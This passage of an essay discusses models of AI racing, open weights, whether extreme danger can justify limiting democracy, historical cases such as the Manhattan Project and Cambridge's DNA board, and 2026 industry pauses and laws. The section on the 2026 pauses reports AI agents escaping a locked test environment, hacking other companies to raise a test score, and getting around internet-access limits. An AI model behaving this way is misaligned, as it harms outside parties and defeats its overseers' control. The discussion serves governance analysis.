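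A firm also has less reason to stop if it thinks its rival may be reckless enough never to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment, suggests that a pause should also come early. In the model, evenly matched firms both pause while their systems are only a little more advanced than is safe, but race once their systems are far beyond that point.

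In several newer models, more competitors tend to increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms will race even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares laboratories acting separately with laboratories under a common rule. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

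| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, separately | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, separately | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories, separately | 15 months | 81% |
| One common rule for every laboratory | 69 months | 6% |

The same three laboratories can thus face a 75 per cent risk if each sets its own pace, or a 6 per cent risk under a common rule. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market but counts only its own share of the added danger. If one laboratory slows down alone, it reduces the risk much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

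Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and warns that his figures are illustrations. They also assume that the common rule may delay the end of the period for a long time. If the delay is limited to a year, the risk is still 47 per cent. The rule does what is best for the laboratories, without counting what the public might gain from new technology or lose in a catastrophe.

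Nearly all of this is theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence, since participants in a simplified race made less safe choices when they fell behind. But the main findings were exploratory, and the participants had far less to lose than people who could lose a company.

### One central project or several

These models might seem to be a reason for merging the leading AI companies into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers how a merger would affect racing, security and concentration of power in the West.

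A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this might matter less than it seems, because governments could restrain the companies anyway, and because competition can also improve safety. A company may look for faults in its rivals' systems, or publish safety research to appear more responsible than its rivals. Hadshar and Davidson may be too hopeful about competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious one, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

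The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a project founded to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. Greater hostility could also cancel the benefit of having fewer projects. In the race model, going from five teams to two reduces the risk on its own, but if hostility rises from 0.5 to 1 at the same time and everyone knows everyone's skill, the chance of disaster stays at 67 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

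Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without anyone's agreement, which adds another decision-maker. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke more serious attacks before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American government could not protect several projects, but say they are not experts on this.

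Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the knowledge and the motive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, and it would work more closely with the president, which could make a coup easier. Its founders could set up checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. Competing companies limit one another out of self-interest, which is harder to remove than a rule.

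They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they think nobody should be confident either way. This conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent and expects a merger to cut it substantially could accept their analysis and still want a single project.

Merging laboratories is also a crude way to remove the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, replacing five laboratories with one cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 41 per cent to 10. But if the five stay separate and need approval from an outside body with an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to about 4 per cent. Forethought suggests an arrangement of this kind, in which several projects would need a central body's permission to train significantly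 more capable AI, and no single project would control the technology.

Elected representatives or a citizens' assembly could supply that approval. Their errors might be more independent than those of another panel of AI engineers, but they might also be more frequent. An approving body that is wrong half the time would cut the risk only from 41 per cent to about 20 per cent, and would also block many good projects.

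### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights gives people access to it but no say over what the company builds next. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, it hugely increases the number of people who can act alone without adding anyone whose agreement is needed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people download a model that could help someone design a deadly virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way. The chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. If the model is too weak to help, the number of users hardly matters, so this is an argument against releasing dangerous models, not against open release in general. But developers can misjudge what a model can do, and they cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

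The unilateralist's curse also applies to the decision to release a model. If five companies have similar models and four keep them private, the fifth can still make the technology available to everyone. Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, but publishing the mechanism gave their readers no vote on whether to build more bombs.

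Openness could still reduce the danger from racing. In Gan's ideal case, every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research advances all the others equally, so they all slow to the pace of the common rule. But in practice, companies usually publish late and keep their best work private, which preserves the reason to race, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. Gan's model also leaves out misuse by people outside the laboratories.

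The best argument for open weights is that they make it harder for one company or government to keep powerful AI to itself. Some of that benefit may be available at lower risk. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading developer to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Rivals could then stay close enough to limit the leader's power, while only a few companies would get the weights. But closer rivals might race harder, and the public would still depend on those companies to decide what to build.

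A government could give its citizens a say by requiring public approval before a company releases the weights of a dangerous model. The government would have to work with other countries, because a model released legally in one country can be downloaded in any other.

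## Whether extreme danger can justify limiting democracy

Requiring public approval would involve more people in decisions about dangerous AI, but some philosophers have considered limiting democracy instead. If ordinary voters handle extreme dangers badly, a society might be right to give some of them less power, or to suspend democratic procedures until the danger has passed. These proposals would reduce people's power to choose who governs them, whereas the measures discussed with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would mainly reduce their privacy.

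Every democracy already limits what a majority can do. Courts strike down laws that elected parliaments have passed, and constitutions put some questions beyond an ordinary vote. But these limits leave each adult with one vote. The dispute is about whether the risk of extinction could justify going further.

### The veil of ignorance

One argument for a lasting change starts from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their place in society, wealth, talents, religion and aims in life. Someone who might turn out to be a Catholic, a Muslim or an atheist would not agree to a state church with the power to jail unbelievers. People behind the veil still know general facts about politics, economics and psychology, so they can predict how a rule would work.

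Rawls thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of speech, freedom of conscience, and an equal right to vote and hold office. The second allows inequalities in wealth and position only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off. On this view, a country that gave graduates two votes would be unjust, even if the graduates governed it well.

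The veil also hides which generation each person belongs to, so people have to choose rules they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls used this idea to consider how much each generation should save for the next, but he did not discuss existential risk.

### The case for allowing other systems

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), apply Rawls's veil of ignorance to the risk of human extinction. A person who might be born in 2100 would not want the people of 2026 to have followed rules that made extinction more likely. Rawls also accepted that a society must meet people's basic needs before they can make use of their liberties, and people must be alive to use them at all. People behind the veil would therefore care a great deal about preventing extinction, and would want to know whether equal voting rights help or hinder that effort.

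Porter and Gibbons think democracies have three weaknesses that could hinder it.

- **Ignorance.** A single vote almost never decides a national election, so a citizen who spends a hundred hours studying AI policy gets almost nothing in return. Most people sensibly spend the time on something else, and politicians then respond to badly informed voters.
- **Irrationality.** A mistaken political belief costs the person who holds it very little, while giving it up may cost her friends. Voters therefore have little reason to correct their errors.
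- **Short-termism.** A government that stockpiles vaccines has to find the money this year, but a later government may get the credit. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters can see before the next election.

Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible, but they do not claim to know of a better system. They compare the choice to betting on several horse races after seeing just one of the horses, which has three legs in casts. The gambler can't say which horse will win, but he has good reason to doubt that the injured horse will win every race.

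Porter and Gibbons conclude that people behind the veil of ignorance have a reason to stop treating equal political liberty as a requirement of justice. Societies could then try different systems and compare the results, which they call "political experimentalism". Each system would still have to respect the rest of Rawls's principles, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, so a dictatorship would not qualify, but an epistocracy or a legislature chosen by lot might.

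Whether the second example limits democracy depends on how the word is defined. Porter and Gibbons use it for systems in which all citizens have an equal vote, so they count government by lottery as undemocratic. Yet a legislature of randomly chosen citizens might give ordinary people more influence over AI than they get from choosing a party every few years. Someone who wants the public to have a say could support trying such a legislature and still oppose an epistocracy.

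Porter and Gibbons say their reason is significant but may not be decisive. Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty was about self-respect, since a citizen whose vote counts for less than her neighbour's may conclude that her country considers her inferior. Porter and Gibbons answer that unequal power need not imply unequal worth. Judges who can overturn laws have a power that other citizens lack, and few people feel insulted by it. But being a judge is a job, while nearly every adult can vote, so losing the vote would surely feel more like a demotion than not being a judge does.

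This test for democracy is also very hard to pass, because probably no system always keeps every existential risk as low as possible. Free speech might fail the test too, because it can help people spread instructions for making a deadly virus. Porter and Gibbons accept that the same reasoning might count against other liberties if they hinder efforts to prevent extinction. Many readers will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the test, since people do not usually expect a right to minimise danger before they recognise it.

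### Many judges and better democracies

One objection is that a large group can judge well even when its members know little. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each has a 49 per cent chance.

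Porter and Gibbons doubt that real voters have even a 50 per cent chance of being right on many important questions, including existential risk. Voters also influence one another, which violates the condition of independence, and the right answer is often not on the ballot. Others defend democracy by arguing that a varied group can pool more knowledge than a few experts, or that voters can follow a party or newspaper they trust. Porter and Gibbons reply that a varied group still needs some minimum competence, and that people often choose their newspaper because it entertains them or agrees with them.

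These are good reasons to doubt that a crowd is always wise, but they also apply to small groups, such as engineers who rely on the same tests and share the same incentives.

Defenders of democracy can also point out that democracies are richer than other countries and suffer fewer famines, and that some researchers think they deal better with climate change. Porter and Gibbons answer that free markets, courts and civil liberties may explain much of this success. Most undemocratic countries today are authoritarian, so their failures are weak evidence of how a liberal country without equal voting would perform.

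Countries that protect civil liberties without letting people elect their government are rare, and their freedoms may not last. British Hong Kong came fairly close in its last decades. It had independent courts and a lively press, although London appointed its governor and residents could not elect their government. Those freedoms depended on decisions in London and later Beijing, and they shrank sharply after China imposed a national security law in 2020. One case can't prove that civil liberties need the vote to protect them, but it suggests one reason why so few such countries exist.

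Another objection is that democracies could reform themselves. They could appoint an ombudsman for future generations, protect those generations in the constitution, reserve seats for young people or give their votes more weight, or add a chamber of citizens chosen by lot. Porter and Gibbons think such reforms would help but not be enough, because a voter can care about the distant future and still support a foolish policy. Giving the young extra votes would also violate equal political liberty.

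They are most hopeful about chambers chosen by lot, whose members could hear from experts and deliberate at length, though they think a chamber that excluded especially ignorant people might do better. It might, but reform doesn't have to produce the best possible system. If a citizens' chamber solved most of the problem, few people would want to give up equal voting for whatever further improvement an exam might bring.

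### How well the argument fits AI

Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as distant, improbable and complex. A large asteroid may not threaten humanity for millions of years, and Ord puts the chance of a catastrophic stellar explosion in the next century at one in a billion. A politician facing an election next year has almost no reason to think about either risk.

AI fits this description poorly if the danger is near. Ord thinks misaligned AI is far more likely than either of those to cause a catastrophe this century, and several heads of AI companies expect extremely capable systems within a few years. The politicians who ignore the warnings might therefore still be in office when the catastrophe happens. Porter and Gibbons allow for exceptions to their description, and their argument does not depend on AI. People behind the veil may rely only on facts that are not seriously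 disputed. Porter and Gibbons include nuclear war and engineered pandemics among these, but they acknowledge that whether misaligned AI is an existential risk at all remains controversial.

Complexity is a better match for AI, which Porter and Gibbons use as their example of a risk that nobody can properly understand without knowing some computer science and decision theory. But refusing a project takes less knowledge than making it safe, just as a patient can sensibly refuse an operation she could not perform. Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that American voters are more inclined to slow AI down than the companies building it are. Voters' main failing seems to be inattention, since most rank AI well below other issues. Giving better-informed people more votes might correct that, but so might holding a separate vote on AI.

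A near danger also leaves little time for political experiments. A country would need years to set up an epistocracy and several elections to see how well it worked. Researchers couldn't directly test which system best prevents extinction, so they would have to judge each one by how well it handled other long-term problems. If superintelligence were five years away, the results would come too late.

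### Who would write the exam

Most forms of epistocracy need a way to identify well-informed people, and the usual proposal is an exam. Some versions would restrict voting to people who pass. Others would let a council of people who had passed a harder exam veto badly made laws. Whoever writes the questions for either exam could favour their own supporters.

Critics of epistocracy often treat such abuse as almost inevitable. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, thinks it would be harder than they suppose. Opponents could challenge a rigged exam in court, as American voters have sometimes won challenges to electoral districts drawn to favour one racial group. They could also predict likely questions and teach their supporters the answers.

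Gibbons admits that both defences have serious limits. Judges may side with the government or refuse to rule, as the United States Supreme Court did in 2019 on districts drawn to favour a party. Choosing questions that your supporters can already answer is also easier than teaching the answers to millions of people. Another reason for doubt is that Southern states used literacy tests for decades to stop Black Americans from voting, and the Supreme Court upheld one such test as late as 1959. Congress began to suspend the tests in 1965.

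An exam on AI would be especially easy to bias because experts disagree about the central facts. Suppose a question asks whether current training methods can reliably make a superintelligence safe. Marking "no" as correct would exclude many people who want to build one, and marking "yes" as correct would exclude many who want a ban. Leaving the question out would avoid the dispute, but a passing score would then be weak evidence that a voter understands the danger. Many of the people best qualified to write the questions also work for AI companies, which have much to gain from the result.

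Gibbons points out a possible advantage of epistocracy. Lobbyists often get their way because they follow a subject closely and most voters don't, so better-informed voters might notice when a politician does an AI company a favour. But the exam has to select informed people for this to work, so the government could destroy the benefit by rigging the questions.

He then argues that if the danger of capture is a decisive reason against epistocracy, it may also be decisive against institutions that many people accept. A government can use rules against misinformation to silence its critics, or change immigration and tax policy to attract voters who support it and drive away those who don't. He finds no clear evidence that capture is more likely under epistocracy, or that it alone would violate basic rights.

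A more important difference seems to be that voters can remove a government that abuses the tax system, but people may have no peaceful way to remove a government that has chosen who can vote. With transformative AI, those who kept their votes might permanently stop everyone else from regaining theirs.

### Safety as the foundation of legitimacy

A society might keep equal voting in normal times and limit democracy only in an emergency. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) defends a version of this idea and distinguishes two parts of a government's legitimacy. "Foundational legitimacy" comes from keeping people safe, now and in the future, and from securing essentials such as food, water and shelter. "Contingent legitimacy" comes from using power in ways that people can accept.

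What people find acceptable in a government has changed a great deal. Many once thought a ruler's ancestry or religion gave him the right to rule, while most people in liberal countries now expect elections and individual rights. But in Mittiga's view, no government is legitimate if it can't protect its people. A government can usually keep people safe while respecting their rights. When the two conflict in a grave emergency, Mittiga argues that safety comes first, because people have to survive in order to live well.

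Mittiga notes that democracies already act as if extreme danger can justify limiting democracy. Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court during the American Civil War, and many governments restricted movement and postponed elections during the Covid pandemic. For climate change, Mittiga suggests that a government might be justified in censoring false information, making people eat less meat, or overriding a referendum that rejected a carbon tax, if nothing else could prevent catastrophe. He says this is a warning and not an endorsement of authoritarian rule, and that people who want to avoid such measures should act early enough to make them unnecessary.

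Mittiga would also allow emergency powers only when they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of working, and go no further than the danger requires. He denies that a government can claim them against a threat it is causing. In 2019 Chile's government imposed curfews and sent soldiers onto the streets after protests over metro fares. Mittiga argues that this was illegitimate because the government's own actions were the real source of the danger and peaceful solutions were available.

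These limits would rule out many emergency measures against AI.

| Mittiga's condition | How it could apply to AI |
|---|---|
| The measure is necessary | Western voters already lean towards caution, so taking power from them may remove a restraint |
| It has a reasonable chance of working | Experts disagree about what would make a superintelligence safe |
| It goes no further than the danger requires | Closing a laboratory might pass, but cancelling an election probably would not |
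| The government is not causing the danger | A government racing to build superintelligence could not use the risk to justify its own powers |

The conditions for limiting democracy would be easier to meet if voters insisted on launching a system that nearly every independent scientist considered deadly. Even then, a court or a second chamber might be able to delay the launch without suspending democracy.

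Emergency powers should also end when the emergency does, but the danger from AI might never end, because once people know how to build a superintelligence, somebody could always try again. Mittiga expects climate change to alter standards of legitimacy permanently, perhaps by giving experts a larger role or even a veto over legislation. A permanent emergency over AI could likewise turn temporary emergency powers into the normal way of governing.

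Somebody must also decide when an emergency has begun. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever makes that decision. Mittiga mentions the emergency article in Germany's Weimar constitution, which provided a legal route to dictatorship. Requiring the legislature to renew emergency powers every few weeks helps only while the legislature is willing and able to refuse.

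Mittiga's critics question whether safety and democracy conflict. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* argues that Western states have failed on climate change because they are not democratic enough. If companies that profit from pollution have more influence than voters, reducing voters' power would make the problem worse. The same could be true of AI companies. The essay *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency* notes that Mittiga leaves aside whether authoritarian governments perform better. Mittiga acknowledges this, but his conclusion has little practical use without an answer, because a government that abandons democracy and fails to make people safer has lost both kinds of legitimacy.

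The step from "nobody can live well without living" to "safety comes first" also needs care. People need food to enjoy friendship, but they do not give up their friends for a little more food. It may be worth sacrificing almost anything to avoid certain death, but much less to lower the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Mittiga requires the threat to be serious and credible but does not say how probable it must be. Brinkmann (2025), a review of Mittiga's later book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, describes the catastrophe to avoid as the loss of the conditions that make justice and political stability possible. An inescapable tyranny would also destroy the conditions for justice, so the same concern counts against creating powers that could lead to one.

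### What experts do not know

The American political scientist Robert Dahl objected to leaving life-and-death decisions to experts, even on extremely technical subjects. In the lecture *Las armas nucleares*, adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) discussed rule by "guardians", a small elite with superior knowledge and virtue. Plato and Confucius defended versions of this idea, and Lenin's followers used another to justify rule by a single party. Dahl gave the lecture in Chile, then a military dictatorship.

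Dahl chose nuclear weapons because they seemed the best case for guardianship. Few subjects are as complex, and no other decision could kill as many people. But guardians would need moral as well as technical knowledge, and the will to act for the public good. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small group who set American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

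He listed moral questions that no physicist or general could settle by calculation, such as how great a risk of nuclear war a country may run to deter an enemy, which targets it may attack, and whether it would ever be right to surrender. Experts can supply facts that are relevant to all of these questions. In a 1962 West German defence ministry war game, for example, attacks aimed only at military targets would have killed 10 to 15 million people. But an expert can't prove from that figure whether such an attack is ever justified.

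Dahl explained that a decision under risk depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, how likely it is, and how willing people are to gamble. An AI researcher may be unusually good at estimating the chance that a system will deceive its testers, but her training does not equip her to judge whether curing most cancers would justify a 2 per cent risk of extinction, or whether people would be right to prefer a slower and safer route.

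In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's defense of democracy. As Shaveko presents it, Dahl argues that ordinary people know as much about morality as any elite, that an elite would not do what is right unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko replies that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing takes, and therefore doubts that everyone should have the vote. Although some people are wiser than others, it is hard to identify them by a method the rest would trust, since an exam can test knowledge of economics much more easily than good judgment or concern for strangers.

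Porter and Gibbons could give a better reply. Supporters of epistocracy need not assume that informed voters are morally superior, because people who misunderstand the facts may vote against what they themselves care about. A voter who wants above all to protect her children might support a dangerous launch because she believed an advertisement's claim that it was safe.

One way to respect both points is to let citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means. The public might decide that nobody may launch a system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and scientists would judge which systems passed. But this works badly when the scientists disagree. If credible estimates for one system ran from one in ten million to one in twenty, choosing which to trust would partly be a decision about how cautious to be. Dahl thought moral and factual judgments were mixed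 in this way, so the public would also need some part in judging which systems passed.

In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont criticises "expertocratic shortcuts" that depend on citizens' blind deference to experts. People defer to experts when they board a plane or take medicine, but they can usually see a long safety record or ask for a second opinion. They have much less evidence to rely on when a company announces that the first superintelligence is safe.

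Dahl knew that real democracies often left nuclear decisions to a few people. In a 1953 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy itself* (Foreign Policy In Focus) quotes a similar complaint, that many citizens treat voting as their only responsibility and leave policy to politicians and experts. Dahl's argument gives people a reason to want a say but doesn't show how they could get one in practice when governments keep the important facts secret.

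### The bomb and the atmosphere

The United States had already faced a decision of this kind during the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen. If the reaction spread, it could burn the whole atmosphere and kill nearly everything on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the matter to Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the project.

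Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon found errors in Teller's assumptions. Further calculations indicated that burning air would lose heat too quickly for the reaction to spread. The project tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. A report by three of the physicists the following year supported the conclusion of the calculations, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

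According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton told her that the scientists would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe disputed her account and said there had never been any such chance. A risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Many people would agree, but others would have preferred a tiny risk of extinction to certain slavery. Compton's knowledge of physics gave him no special authority to decide between these views.

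Asking the public would have revealed the bomb to Germany and Japan, so secrecy had a justification. But Germany surrendered two months before the test, which removed the danger that had persuaded many of the scientists to join. Nearly everyone outside the United States also had no part in the decision. *The arsenal and the ballot box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because any one state leaves out most of the people their use would affect. A fire that burned the whole atmosphere would have been the extreme case, because it would have affected everyone.

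The scientists were right about the air, but nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes on other occasions. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat.

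### The laboratory in Cambridge

Three decades after the first atomic test, the city government of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave ordinary residents a central role in a dispute over recombinant DNA research. Dahl included this research among the exceptionally technical problems that might seem to call for guardians. Scientists resumed it under safety guidelines after the Asilomar conference of 1975, and Harvard University then planned a laboratory in Cambridge for experiments that required fairly strict containment. Some scientists, including Harvard faculty, feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease.

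The city council held crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976. In July it asked researchers to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the pause. The city manager appointed a review board of eight people, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer and a doctor.

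The board spent about four months studying the subject and questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards such as a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February, about seven months after the process began.

The board's work is evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical danger. Its members did not panic and ban the research, nor did they simply approve what Harvard wanted. Because each member had one of eight votes instead of one of millions, they also had a good reason to study the question, which Porter and Gibbons say voters lack. The board's work therefore supports giving well-briefed citizens a part in decisions about AI, but it is weaker evidence for a referendum in which most voters have heard only the advertisements.

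The recombinant DNA case does not show that the board judged the danger better than Harvard's scientists would have. The research turned out to be much safer than its critics had feared, so the result would have been just as harmless if the board had approved it without thinking. For the same reason, the Manhattan Project is not good evidence for private judgment. The bomb could not have ignited the air, however the scientists made their decision.

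Comparing the two cases also does not show how much difference public involvement made, because almost everything else differed too. The physicists worked in secret during a world war, while the board met in peacetime and discussed published research. Cambridge could wait seven months, partly because the laboratory did not yet exist. The council had little power over the technology as a whole, because the researchers could have moved to another city if it had refused permission. Residents had elected the council, which made the final decision, but they did not choose the board's members.

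A government could use a similar board when it has to keep an AI danger secret. Before any emergency, the government could choose a few dozen citizens by lot, check them for security risks, and show them evidence it couldn't publish. The citizens could then decide whether a risky test should go ahead. But they would depend on the developer for much of their information unless independent scientists could also inspect the system.

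## Who decides now, and what the main proposals would change

Cambridge's elected council could hold up research while citizens examined it, but the companies building the most capable AI systems in 2026 faced no comparable check. When their systems misbehaved, the companies decided for themselves whether to stop and when to start again, although the American government sometimes controlled who could use the finished product.

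### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

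In August OpenAI announced it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and on 28 August it restarted its largest planned training run. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted more work after another agent got around limits on its internet access. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

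These pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, since two leading companies slowed down without a binding agreement. But a pause of a few weeks costs much less than a pause of a year, and a company whose agents are attacking strangers' computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them. The public also had no say in the terms. OpenAI decided which safeguards were good enough, and it stood to lose money for as long as it judged them inadequate.

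The companies were not completely free, since the government could keep a finished model from customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. But export controls exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a company may train a more dangerous model and keep it in its own laboratory.

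The government's other main tool was an order President Trump signed in June, which asked companies to give officials early access to new models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days for this voluntary review and the final one only 30. The order gave officials no power to block a model's release, even if they found it dangerous.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

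In late July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that they wanted the tools ready for later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

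One such tool might be a reliable way to check that a rival has stopped training, which would help with the problem Hassabis and Amodei described in January. The request does not specify who would decide to use the tools. A president, a treaty organisation or a committee of the companies could decide, but voters could remove only the president.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down because AI was already speeding up AI research, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His plan has three steps.

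- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside inspectors the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors working among their staff in the same way.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
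- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. That promise covers the use of AI, but not the decision whether to build it. In his second step, "democratic" describes the countries where the companies are based, not how the companies would reach a decision.

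He wanted the companies to start without waiting for legislation because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing very quickly, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back capabilities would do little about a system that escapes from the laboratory.

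Governments were less welcoming. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto concluded from these reactions that a slowdown probably would not happen.

### The White House accord

Trump did accept a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and executives from six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It has four layers. Engineers monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems. A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works.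 An outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise but not the law. Every layer of oversight is inside the company or works with it, and the public's only part was electing the president who signed the accord.

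On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If officials use the term for both a translation app and a system that could outwit everyone, a ban on superintelligence will become harder to explain to voters.

### Laws that bind developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Few other public bodies have a clear legal power to take a model off the market.

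Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. A code of practice from July 2025 partly addresses this by asking developers to consider whether people could lose control of a model, but signing it is voluntary. The Commission's strongest powers also concern models on the European market, and do much less about a system that an American company has finished but not released.

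California, Illinois and New York also have laws aimed at the leading developers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill intended to prevent catastrophic harm. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Companies that raise tens of billions of dollars can easily afford these fines.

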